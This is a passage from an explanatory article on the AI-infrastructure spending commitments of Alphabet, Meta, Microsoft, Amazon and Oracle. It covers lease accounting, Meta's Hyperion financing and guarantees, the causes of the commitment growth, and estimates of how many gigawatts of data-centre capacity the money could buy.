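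Equipment waiting for a building or a power connection takes even longer to affect profit, because depreciation doesn't begin until the equipment is ready for use. Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets that were not yet ready for use at the end of September, mostly servers and data centres under construction or assembly.

A company that rents computing capacity normally deducts the cost from its profit month by month. If it permanently stops using capacity that it still has to pay for, and the contract isn't a lease, it generally has to record the remaining cost at once. This gives managers a reason to find some use for the machines, even one of little value.

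### Cisco in 2001

Cisco Systems, which makes the switches and routers that direct internet traffic, ran into similar trouble at the end of the dot-com boom. During 2000 it couldn't get enough parts to meet demand, so it built up stocks and signed longer-term commitments for components that took a long time to arrive. Then many of its customers, including internet and telephone start-ups that relied on borrowed money, stopped buying.

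Cisco's sales fell 30%, from $6.75 billion in the quarter ending in January 2001 to $4.73 billion in the quarter ending in April. In the April quarter it took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory and reported a net loss of about $2.7 billion. The charge covered parts that Cisco had committed to buy as well as parts already in its warehouses. Cisco was able to use or sell some of those parts, so it added $187 million back to profit in the following quarter.

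Cisco's situation resembled that of 2026. It signed its commitments because parts were scarce, and the scarcity made demand look more solid than it was. Its charge equalled almost half of a quarter's sales. The same share of Alphabet's sales in the second quarter of 2026 would be about $57 billion, more than its operating profit of $40.8 billion for the quarter.

But Alphabet is unlikely to take a charge of that kind, because it is buying most of its equipment to use, whereas Cisco was buying parts for products to sell. The rule that forced Cisco to record its loss at once would apply only to Alphabet's orders for inventory. Alphabet could also use unsold TPU systems in its own data centres, an option Cisco didn't have with its surplus router parts. And Alphabet has a large advertising business to absorb the cost, while Cisco's losses came from the business that provided nearly all of its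 income.

Alphabet's position is worse than Cisco's in one respect. Cisco took most of the damage in a single quarter, but Alphabet's supply agreements run through 2032. If Alphabet has ordered too much, it could be receiving and depreciating unwanted equipment well into the 2030s.

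## How do data-centre leases of up to 30 years work?

The other $1.3 trillion is future rent, mostly for data centres that landlords have not yet handed over. These leases last much longer than chip orders. BTW Media reported that in July 2026 alone, Meta signed about $68 billion of data-centre leases with terms of 18 to 20 years. Some of its other leases run for 30 years. Servers last about six years, so a company that rents a building for 20 years will need three or four sets of them to keep it in use. The $3 trillion excludes the cost of most of the later sets because nobody has ordered them yet.

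### One lease, from signature to rent

A hypothetical developer has a plot of land and the promise of a grid connection. It wants to build a $1 billion data centre, but few banks will lend that much for a building with no tenant, so it finds a tenant before it starts to build. In January 2026 a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $100 million a year.

The developer shows the lease to a bank and borrows $800 million. The developer and its investors provide the other $200 million. The bank cares more about the tenant than about the developer, because the rent will repay the loan. Developers borrow against leases just as suppliers borrow against purchase commitments, according to the Morgan Stanley analysis reported by Axios.

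Construction takes two years, and in January 2028 the developer hands over a building with working power and cooling. Accountants call this handover commencement. It can come long after the lease is signed. According to Sean, Microsoft's unstarted leases commence between its 2027 and 2034 financial years, and Meta's between late 2026 and 2036. The tenant installs its servers and starts paying rent. If the bank charges 7%, about $56 million of the first year's rent goes on interest. The rest repays part of the loan and covers the developer's costs and profit.

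Real leases are more complicated. Some tenants pay before handover. In 2025, Alphabet paid $1.1 billion on leases that hadn't started. If the building is late, the tenant can often claim a rent reduction and may be able to cancel after a long enough delay. Tenants also tend to pay for electricity on top of the rent. The $1.3 trillion excludes charges that vary with use, which can be large. Variable costs and similar items made up a quarter of Meta's $4.5 billion lease bill in 2025.

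### When the liability appears

Until handover, the tenant's $1.5 billion of future rent appears only in the notes to its accounts. At handover, US accounting rules require the tenant to record a liability for the rent and an asset of about the same size for the right to use the building. The liability is less than $1.5 billion because the rules measure it at present value, which is what the future payments are worth today. A company that owes $100 million in ten years could cover the debt by setting aside a smaller sum now and letting it earn interest.

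For equal payments at the end of each year, the formula is:

present value = annual payment × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Payments of $100 million a year for 15 years at 6% have a present value of $971 million.

| Date | Unstarted lease in the notes | Liability on the balance sheet | Rent paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026, lease signed | $1,500m | Nothing | Nothing |
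| January 2028, building handed over | None | $971m | Nothing |
| End of 2028 | None | $929m | $100m |
| End of 2042 | None | $0 | $1,500m |

The tenant pays $100 million in the first year, but the liability falls by only $42 million because the other $58 million counts as interest.

The same formula gives a rough present value for Meta's $355.7 billion of leases that have not yet started. Suppose Meta paid that sum in 30 equal annual instalments of about $11.9 billion, beginning a year from now. At 6%, the present value would be about $163 billion, less than half the total. At 4.3%, the average rate Meta was using for its operating leases at the end of 2025, it would be about $198 billion.

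Thirty years is the longest term in Meta's leases, though, and shorter terms bring the payments closer:

| Payments spread evenly over | Present value at 4.3% | Present value at 6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | $198bn | $163bn |
| 20 years | $235bn | $204bn |

These figures are calculated as if every lease began today. Many begin years from now, so their present value is lower. But the delay won't reduce the liability Meta eventually records, because Meta will discount each lease's payments only back to the day of handover.

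Applying the percentages in this table to the whole $1.3 trillion would give liabilities of roughly $600 billion to $860 billion. The difference matters when comparing the leases with the companies' debts, because debts on a balance sheet exclude future interest, while the $1.3 trillion includes the interest built into decades of rent. The gap is smaller for leases already partway through. At the end of 2025, Meta owed $33.5 billion of future rent on its operating leases and recorded it as a liability of $25.2 billion.

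Accountants deduct the cost of a lease from profit in one of two ways. If the lease covers most of a building's useful life, or the rent adds up to nearly all of the building's value, it is a finance lease, which they treat much like a purchase with borrowed money. The tenant records depreciation and interest. Any other lease is an operating lease, and the tenant records the rent as a running cost, usually in equal amounts each year. Both kinds appear on the balance sheet once the lease commences.

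The rules also determine how many years of rent to count. Tenants include an optional extension only if they are "reasonably certain" to use it, as Uber puts it in *Note 6* to its accounts. Two companies that expect to stay in identical buildings for 20 years could therefore report very different amounts, depending on how much of that time is optional.

### Meta's Hyperion

Meta is developing Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and their long-lasting power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers. In October 2025 Meta moved the campus into a joint venture, a special-purpose vehicle in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%.

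Meta contributed the land and the unfinished construction. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion, according to Meta (2025). Both sides agreed to pay their share of the development costs, roughly $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. Much of the outside money came from bonds. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, Fortune (2025) reported, and the bond investor PIMCO also bought some.

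Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it to as many as 20. In its accounts for March 2026, Meta (2026) put its initial lease commitment at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta had signed for 20 years at the same rent, it would have reported about $62 billion, so the four-year term kept nearly $50 billion out of the lease figures, even if Meta expects to stay.

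Investors would normally hesitate to spend $27 billion on a campus that the only tenant could leave after four years. Meta reassured them with a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the tenant leaves. The agreed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, so it covers all four dates on which Meta could decline to extend the lease.

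Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, by which time the guaranteed value has fallen to $22 billion. Meta owes up to $7 billion if the campus is then worth $15 billion, and nothing if it is worth $25 billion. In practice, each property on the campus has its own guaranteed value, so a high price for one wouldn't offset a loss on another.

Such guarantees are unusual in ordinary property leases, and Uber's leases generally don't include them. At Hyperion the guarantee set off a "heated bidding war" among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, describes two further protections. If construction is late, Meta must still pay full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also pays for any overrun beyond 105% of the budget. If that budget is $27 billion and the campus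 costs $30 billion, Meta would cover about $1.65 billion of the overrun.

Meta puts its maximum possible loss on the project at $45.99 billion:

| What Meta could lose | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.3bn |
| Largest possible guarantee payment | About $28bn |
| Money it has already invested | $2.4bn |
| Money it has still to put in | About $3.3bn |
| Total | $46.0bn |

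Only the $12.3 billion of rent is included in the $1.3 trillion. Meta would lose the whole $46 billion only if it paid four years' rent and then left a worthless campus, which is very unlikely. A smaller but still large loss is more plausible, because Meta is most likely to leave during a glut of computing capacity, when the campus would be hard to let or sell.

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it doesn't consider a payment "probable", the test under accounting rules. It has also not recorded the extensions, which implies that it isn't reasonably certain to stay. Together, these judgements mean that Meta may well leave Hyperion, and that if it does, the campus will probably hold most of its value. Both could be true if demand for large data centres stays strong. But a campus of this size has few possible tenants, and it would be odd for Meta to leave when every rival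 wanted more space.

Another judgement keeps the campus itself off Meta's balance sheet. A company must include a vehicle of this kind in its own accounts if it controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's finances and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Meta manages the construction and the property, but it concluded that the most important activities are finding new tenants and selling the buildings, and that it doesn't control those. If it had decided otherwise, it would have had to put the whole campus on its balance sheet, as Alphabet did with Intersect.

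Meta's auditor, EY, singled out this treatment in its report on the 2025 accounts. Auditors do this for matters that needed especially difficult judgement, and it doesn't mean EY thought the accounts were wrong. gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) overstates EY's notice by calling it a warning.

In July 2026 Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock to build a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, with the same 80/20 ownership, a four-year lease and four options to extend (Meta, 2026). BlackRock is borrowing $12.5 billion towards it, and Meta is guaranteeing a value of about $13 billion. At Hyperion the bankers raised just over $27 billion of debt, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on the site invest24, against a guarantee of about $28 billion. In both cases the guarantee starts out slightly larger than the debt, so the lenders are relying heavily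 on Meta's credit even though Meta isn't the borrower.

### Alphabet's guarantees

Alphabet's guarantees of up to $98.5 billion carry a different risk. They help newer companies rent data centres that landlords and banks wouldn't otherwise trust them to pay for.

In an early example from August 2025, TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company with a large power supply in New York State, agreed to lease data-centre space to Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Fluidstack was far from having the credit rating that lenders want from a tenant on a ten-year lease. Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, which allowed TeraWulf to borrow to build. In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf.

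This kind of promise is a credit backstop. Meta's guarantee pays out if a building loses value, while Alphabet's pays out if a tenant in someone else's building stops paying rent. As long as Fluidstack pays its rent, the lease belongs in Fluidstack's accounts and is not counted in Alphabet's $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started. If Fluidstack failed and Alphabet took over the lease, Alphabet would have to report the rent as its own.

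The right to take over a lease makes these guarantees less risky than the $98.5 billion figure suggests. When Alphabet is short of space, a tenant's failure could even help by freeing a finished building with a power connection. But if several tenants failed together because demand for AI computing had fallen, Alphabet would be paying for buildings it didn't need and couldn't easily sublet.

The accounts don't show this risk very well. A company that gives a guarantee records a liability for the guarantee's initial value and for the losses it expects. If default looks unlikely, both amounts are small compared with the maximum the company could have to pay, which appears only in the notes.

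### How a tenant can leave

A company can back out most easily before it signs a lease. Companies often reserve a site with a preliminary agreement while they negotiate, and many of these agreements aren't binding. After signing, the tenant generally needs the landlord's consent to leave early, unless the lease includes a right to terminate. Some leases let the tenant leave early for a fee. Others allow it only if the landlord breaches the lease, usually by delivering the building or the power too late.

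Otherwise, the tenant can look for someone else to use the building. In a sublease, the original tenant still owes the full rent and collects what it can from the new occupant. If it pays $100 million a year and sublets for $60 million, it loses $40 million a year, and it loses all $100 million if the new occupant goes bankrupt. In an assignment, another company takes over the lease. The landlord usually has to agree, and its bank may also have a say, because replacing Microsoft with a start-up makes the loan riskier. The original tenant often has to guarantee the rent after an assignment, so it is still liable if the new tenant doesn't pay.

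A tenant can also wait for the lease to end and not renew. Leaving at Hyperion's first break in 2033 costs little if the campus has kept its value. On a 20-year lease without a break, the tenant could be paying for an unwanted building for most of two decades.

When a tenant gives up space, it may have to write down the asset it recorded when the lease began. Meta wrote off $1.76 billion on operating leases in 2023, while it was giving up offices. Its leases that have not yet started now total about 200 times that amount.

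### Microsoft's dropped leases in 2025

In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases with at least two private data-centre operators in the United States. The leases covered a couple of hundred megawatts of capacity, measured by the power a data centre can use. The El Paso campus will have 1,000 megawatts. The analysts said Microsoft had cited delays to buildings and power supplies to end some leases, and had let preliminary agreements lapse.

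Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" but would keep growing strongly in every region. It also said its plan to spend more than $80 billion that financial year was on track.

A month later TD Cowen said the retreat was much bigger. By its count, Microsoft had abandoned about 2,000 megawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. The analysts thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed, partly because it had decided not to support some additional work for OpenAI. They also said Google and Meta had taken over some of the space.

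In April 2025 Microsoft told investors that it expected to remain short of AI capacity beyond June, which undercut the idea that it had too much. In September it agreed to rent $17.4 billion of computing capacity from Nebius, a newer cloud company, and by June 2026 it had signed $329.1 billion of leases that hadn't started. It may still have been right to drop the earlier sites, which could have been late, badly placed or unsuitable for newer chips.

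The episode is fairly weak evidence that big tenants can leave when they like, though it is sometimes cited that way. Many of the projects were at an early stage, some landlords had missed deadlines, and other tenants were waiting for the space. A company trying to leave a finished building during a slump would have none of these advantages.

### Leasing or owning

Speed is probably the best reason to lease, since a new grid connection can take years. If renting lets a hyperscaler open a data centre a year earlier, the extra income may be worth far more than any saving from owning the building. Leasing also frees cash for servers and spreads the cost of the building over the years in which it earns money.

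The other reason the companies give is flexibility. Meta said that Hyperion's short terms would provide "long-term strategic flexibility". If a new kind of chip needs a different building, Meta can leave after four years without paying rent for the other 16, which an 18-year lease with no early exit wouldn't allow. But the guarantee limits this flexibility, because Meta will have to compensate the campus's owners if the new chips make Hyperion obsolete and it loses value.

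The main argument against leasing is that it costs more, because the developer has to earn a profit and usually pays a higher interest rate than its tenant would. In the invented example, the tenant pays $100 million a year for 15 years. If it had borrowed the $1 billion itself at 5%, it could have repaid the loan over the same period for about $96 million a year, and it would then own the building.

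Hyperion's bonds paid 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt, according to the notes on invest24, which describe this as quite high for debt rated only one notch below Meta's own. Each extra percentage point on $27 billion costs $270 million a year. Meta's rent has to cover that interest, though Meta doesn't pay it directly.

An ordinary lease also keeps the obligation off the balance sheet only until handover. In the example, the tenant then records a $971 million liability, almost as much as if it had borrowed the money to build. Hyperion's short lease terms keep the recorded liability lower for longer, but an investor who adds up the rent and the guarantee will see most of the same risk.

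Ownership also matters when the lease ends, because the owner keeps the land and the grid connection. A 20-year-old data centre may need new cooling and electrical equipment, but the land and the connection could be worth more than they are today. A tenant that still needs the site has to negotiate a new rent with a landlord who knows how hard it would be to move.

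## Why did the commitments grow so fast?

The commitments grew so fast mainly because the companies now order much further ahead. Alphabet is the clearest example. Its capex roughly doubled in the year to September 2026, but its purchase commitments rose almost tenfold. Its leases also grew, but much less.

### Alphabet's orders, quarter by quarter

At the end of September 2025, Alphabet had $93.7 billion of purchase commitments, mostly short-term (normally due within 12 months). By March 2026 Alphabet had $332.4 billion, and in the next three months the total rose by another $479 billion. Nearly all of that increase was for later years, as these figures in billions of dollars show:

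| End of | Short-term | Later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 72.5 | 21.2 | 93.7 |
| March 2026 | 138.0 | 194.4 | 332.4 |
| June 2026 | 200.7 | 610.3 | 811.0 |

By September 2026, Alphabet's purchase commitments totaled $924.4 billion. Over the same year, its leases that had not yet started tripled from $42.6 billion to $130.5 billion. Together, purchases and leases rose from $136 billion to $1,055 billion, the nearly eightfold increase that IT之家 reports.

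### The other four companies

Meta's commitments grew about as fast. In Bloomberg's July count, summarised by 华尔街见闻, they were nearly $700 billion, more than eight times the total a year earlier. Meta added roughly $110 billion over the summer, nearly all of it in purchases.

For Microsoft and Oracle, leases are easier to follow than purchases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) reported in March that Microsoft and Meta had each added nearly $50 billion of leases in a single quarter. The news aggregator Particle News gives the company totals behind that report, and SentiSense gives Meta's for the middle of the year. All figures are in billions of dollars:

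| Leases not yet commenced | September 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | about 55 | 104 | about 183 | 347 | 355.7 |
| Microsoft | about 105 | 155 | about 197 | 329.1 | — |
| Oracle (a month earlier) | 100 | 248 | 261 | — | about 320 |

The September 2025 figures for Meta and Microsoft are the December figures minus $50 billion, and their March figures are unofficial. Meta's total appears to have barely changed over the summer, even though it signed about $68 billion of leases in July alone. The $347 billion may already include those leases, in which case Meta's growth was steadier than it appears in the table.

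Reuters counted $1.09 trillion of future lease payments across all five companies in August, and Bloomberg counted $1.3 trillion in October. The August total was nearly four times the $285 billion of lease liabilities already on the companies' balance sheets, according to Reuters. That ratio overstates the growth to come because the liabilities are discounted to present value and the future payments are not. If both were discounted, the ratio would be closer to two.

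### July and October compared

The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* (2026) says Bloomberg's July count included chip orders, power contracts and leases, as October's does. If Oracle is left out of October's total to make the two counts comparable, the rise since July was about $440 billion, or 18%, rather than the third implied by the headline totals.

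Alphabet accounts for about $153 billion of that and Meta for about $110 billion. The remaining $180 billion or so must come from Amazon and Microsoft, and probably mostly from Amazon, because the Microsoft figure used here for October dates from June.

An 18% rise in three months is still very fast, and if it continued, the total would almost double in a year. But Alphabet's purchase commitments more than doubled between March and June, so the fastest growth was probably over by the first count.

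### Ordering years ahead

A company's outstanding orders depend on how much it buys each year and how far ahead it orders:

purchase commitments ≈ annual spending × years ordered ahead

Suppose a company uses $10 billion of memory a year and orders it six months before delivery. At any time it has about $5 billion on order. If a shortage forces it to order three years ahead, it will have $30 billion on order. Its commitments have risen sixfold, although it isn't using any more memory.

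Applying the formula to Alphabet requires its quarterly capex, which Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, puts at $24.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $51.4 billion a year later. Multiplying each by four gives an annual rate:

| | Capex at an annual rate | Purchase commitments | Years on order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | $96bn | $94bn | 1.0 |
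| September 2026 | $205bn | $924bn | 4.5 |

If Alphabet had doubled its spending but still ordered one year ahead, it would have had about $200 billion of purchase commitments in September 2026. If it had kept spending at the 2025 rate but ordered 4.5 years ahead, it would have had about $430 billion. Alphabet did both, and the effects multiplied, but ordering further ahead mattered more.

The calculation is rough. Some of the commitments are for electricity or for parts for products that Alphabet sells, and these never become capex. Capex is also set to rise, so today's orders will cover less than 4.5 years of actual spending.

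Alphabet's spending plans also suggest that very little of the new ordering was for 2026. In July the company raised its 2026 capex forecast by $15 billion, from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Its purchase commitments had grown by $479 billion in the quarter that had just ended.

Alphabet may be planning far more capacity for 2029 than it would have planned a year ago, and not just ordering the same equipment earlier, but the orders alone don't prove that. In June it had $610 billion of commitments beyond the short-term ones, and it expected to complete most of its supply agreements by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over those three and a half years, that is about $175 billion a year, slightly less than Alphabet is spending now. It will almost certainly place more orders for those years.

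Longer leases could also have increased the commitments, since a 20-year lease adds twice as much as a 10-year lease at the same rent. But in Alphabet's filings, the range of terms for leases that had not yet started barely changed, from one to 25 years in September 2025 to one to 26 years in June 2026. The average term could still have lengthened, but it seems more likely that the company signed leases for more or larger buildings.

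### The shortage of chips and memory

Companies normally avoid committing years ahead because they may end up with the wrong equipment, but they accept that risk when they fear they otherwise won't get any.

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside the processor. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. It takes much more factory capacity than the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity to make memory for other servers, computers and phones. Few factories can do advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory into one working unit. New factories for any of these steps take years to build.

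Intel said in its third-quarter results that shortages of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Intel mainly sells general-purpose processors rather than the accelerators that dominate AI spending, so the shortage has spread well beyond AI chips.

Alphabet has told investors that demand for its AI services is "meaningfully exceeding our available supply". This statement is weak evidence by itself, because any company asking shareholders to fund a huge expansion would like them to believe it. Alphabet's actions are better evidence of a shortage. S&P Global reports that the company warned of lower profit margins in the third quarter because it was renting computing capacity from other cloud companies at a higher cost than its own, which a company with plenty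 of spare capacity wouldn't do.

Shortages can also get worse as buyers react to them. When Alphabet reserves several years of a factory's output, less is left for Meta and Microsoft, which then have more reason to reserve output too. During earlier shortages, some buyers ordered more than they needed in the hope of getting enough, then cancelled the rest. Buyers are less likely to over-order when they can't cancel, so the firm orders of 2026 are better evidence of what the companies expect to need than cancellable orders would be, though those expectations could be wrong.

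The parts shortage is probably the main reason the companies ordered so far ahead. Outsiders can't measure its effect, because they don't know how many of the long-term contracts the companies would have signed if parts had been easy to get.

### Higher prices

Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025, which made each order more expensive. The companies don't disclose how much of their spending is on memory or what prices they have agreed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth comes from price rises.

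Even if the price of everything Alphabet buys had doubled, its $93.7 billion of commitments in September 2025 would have grown only to about $187 billion, leaving more than $730 billion unexplained. A doubling is also far too high an estimate, since Alphabet's orders include electricity, buildings and network equipment as well as memory. Higher prices could explain a larger share of the growth in capex, because Alphabet's capex doubled partly, perhaps, because equipment became more expensive.

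### Changes in what Alphabet counts

Over the summer, Alphabet seems to have switched from counting only "fixed or guaranteed" amounts to counting the maximum each contract allows. This change probably didn't add much more than $95 billion to its purchase commitments.

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by $113 billion in the third quarter, but if the new rule accounts for the whole $95 billion, the real increase was only about $18 billion. The like-for-like rise in Bloomberg's count could also be as low as about $345 billion, or 14%, instead of $440 billion.

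The change hardly affects the full-year comparison. Without the $95 billion, Alphabet's total would have risen about sevenfold instead of nearly eightfold.

An earlier, less noticed change in wording may also have raised Alphabet's reported commitments. In September 2025 the company said that for certain agreements it counted only "the non-cancelable portion or the minimum cancellation fee". The equivalent passages in its March and June 2026 reports omit that phrase. Suppose Alphabet had a $4 billion contract that it could leave for $1.4 billion. Under the 2025 wording it could have listed $1.4 billion. If it now lists the full $4 billion, its reported commitments have grown without any new order.

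Alphabet may have dropped the phrase without changing its method, and the effect of any change is unknown. But a change in method is very unlikely to explain the largest jump, $479 billion between the March and June reports, because both reports describe the purchase commitments in the same words. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for December 2025 mentions content licences but no long-term supply agreements. By June 2026, supply agreements made up most of the $707 billion in commitments. The simplest explanation is that Alphabet signed most of these agreements in 2026.

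### Contracts with customers

Cloud companies also order equipment to fulfil contracts they have won. Oracle is the clearest case. Its unstarted leases rose by $148 billion in the three months to November 2025, but by only $13 billion in the following quarter. Particle News notes that the 2025 surge in Oracle's leases coincided with a large cloud contract with OpenAI. Such a sudden increase is much more consistent with a single big customer than with a general shortage.

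Customer contracts explain less of the growth at Alphabet, although the timing fits. *Alphabet hit $109.9B in Q1 and is starting to sell TPUs* (Morelli, 2026) reports that the company's cloud backlog nearly doubled to more than $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the huge jump in purchase commitments came in the next quarter. Alphabet (2026) put the cloud backlog at $514 billion on its July earnings call, and its total revenue backlog was $567.7 billion by the end of September, according to Rijo.

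However, the backlog grew by only about $335 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while Alphabet added $592 billion to its purchase commitments between April and September alone. Even if every dollar of new backlog required a dollar of equipment, customer contracts would explain little more than half of that increase. The true share must be lower, because customers' payments also have to cover electricity, staff and profit. Alphabet must therefore have ordered much of the equipment for its own services or for customers who haven't signed yet.

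Alphabet's sales of its own AI chips have also added to the commitments, because some of the supply agreements cover parts for inventory. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on the April earnings call that selected customers would be able to install the chips in their own data centres, Morelli reports. Orders jumped in the quarter that began that month. By September Alphabet's inventory had reached $13.3 billion, according to Rijo, but the company doesn't say how much the chip business has added to its orders.

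### Rivalry

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune (2026) in February, "We're in a game of leapfrog now." A company that builds too little may lose cloud customers to a rival and find it hard to win them back. Its managers may well consider that loss worse than having too many servers for a year or two.

All five companies increased their commitments within about a year of each other. Rivalry could explain this, but the same thing would happen if they all faced the same shortage and growing demand, so the timing can't show how much of the growth comes from rivalry.

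Executives' explanations don't settle the question either. Alphabet justifies its spending by pointing to customers it already can't serve. The Next Web reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has compared the present with the early years of Amazon Web Services, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. By that reasoning, a company may be right to order more than its current customers need. An outsider would struggle to tell whether it was doing that or ordering too much for fear of falling behind.

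## How much computing capacity can the money buy?

The $3.2 trillion could probably buy 35 to 60 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity, though some of that capacity would replace servers that are already running. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear power station (Quartz, 2026). The estimate is rough because the companies don't say how much of the money is for chips or electricity, or how much capacity they expect to get.

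### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

Companies describe a modern data centre by the most power it needs to run and cool its servers, because floor space is a poor measure. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that a rack of ordinary servers often uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI servers can use well over 100. The power figure also limits what companies can install, since the grid connection, transformers and cooling system each have a limited capacity.

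Some published figures for power capacity cover the whole site, and others cover only the servers. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt campus uses about 167 megawatts for computing equipment and the rest for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site.

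A gigawatt of new chips also does more work than a gigawatt of old ones. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many calculations per second as its predecessor, according to 卜's Chinese news report *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. It uses about 220 kilowatts instead of roughly 140, so it does about 2.3 times as many calculations for the same amount of power. A company can therefore add a lot of computing without adding gigawatts by putting new chips in an old building, if the cooling system can handle the heat.

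### The price of one gigawatt

The research firm Bernstein estimated in October that a 1 GW data centre would cost between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chips. Cailian Press (2026), in *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本*, gives enough detail to break down the most expensive version, which uses Vera Rubin racks:

| Part of a 1 GW data centre | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| AI chips (GPUs) | $14.1bn |
| Memory, networking and the rest of the racks | $12.7bn |
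| Land and buildings | $4.5bn |
| Power equipment | $3.2bn |
| Cooling | $1.8bn |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2bn |
| Total | $39.5bn |

Using Google's own chips hardly changes the total. One Google system costs less than 40% as much as a Vera Rubin rack, but a gigawatt can power about 9,783 Google systems, compared with 3,557 racks. The whole site therefore still costs about $39 billion. Bernstein is less sure of this figure because Google publishes less about its hardware than Nvidia does.

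Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for 1 GW is similar, at $41 billion. Multiplying the 200-megawatt example by five gives $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and its systems, and $2 billion for extra power infrastructure. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that 1 GW in Abilene, Texas, could cost more than $30 billion, IT之家 reported in October.

Some published figures are much higher. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that 1 GW costs $60 billion to $80 billion. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, put it at $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn's figure and an estimate Bernstein published in June both use the same number of racks at $9.1 million each, so they are very likely the same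 estimate. Bernstein has since lowered it.

Bernstein cut its estimate of a rack's price to $7.5 million, mainly because it now expects high-bandwidth memory to be cheaper and assumes less storage. It also stopped counting storage outside the rack, which a buyer may still need. $40 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable round number for 2026, but prices are changing so quickly that it may not hold for equipment due in 2030.

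### Turning the commitments into gigawatts

Dividing $3.2 trillion by $40 billion per GW gives 80 GW. This figure is too high, because the $3.2 trillion includes decades of rent and electricity, while the $40 billion covers only building a data centre and filling it with servers once. A better method is to estimate the equipment and the buildings separately.

The companies have $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments. Suppose that between 50% and 80% of this is for computing equipment, including the equipment inside the cloud capacity they rent. That share is a guess. At about $27 billion per gigawatt:

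- $950 billion ÷ $27 billion = 35 GW
- $1,520 billion ÷ $27 billion = 56 GW

Orders for components complicate this calculation. Memory and storage chips make up about a quarter of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack, so $100 billion of these chips would be enough for about 16 GW. The buyer would also have to spend more than $300 billion on the other parts. If Alphabet's supply agreements are mostly for memory, its commitments could support more capacity than the calculation suggests, but only if it spends a lot of money it hasn't yet committed.

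The $1.3 trillion of leases is mainly for buildings with power and cooling, which cost about $12.7 billion per gigawatt to build. (Meta's El Paso campus, at $14 billion for 1 GW, is close to this.) At Hyperion, Meta's yearly rent is about 11.4% of the construction budget. The same percentage of $12.7 billion would be about $1.45 billion a year:

- 15 years of rent comes to $21.7 billion per gigawatt, so $1.3 trillion would rent 60 GW
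- 20 years of rent comes to $29 billion per gigawatt, so $1.3 trillion would rent 45 GW

Adding the two results together would count some capacity twice, because the servers have to go in buildings. The companies also build data centres for themselves, so they may well have more space on the way than equipment to fill it. That would make sense, since some of the leases don't begin until the 2030s and the companies have probably ordered few of the servers for those sites.

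Replacing servers reduces the capacity the money can buy. At Bernstein's prices, a 1 GW data centre would need three sets of servers over 18 years, costing about $80 billion, plus $12.7 billion for the site and about $23 billion for electricity. At roughly $116 billion per gigawatt, $3.2 trillion would build and run only about 27 GW for that long. Bernstein's electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour is fairly high, but even free electricity would raise the capacity only to about 34 GW.

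How long the servers last matters much more. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. The cost would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

### Compared with today's capacity and the US power supply

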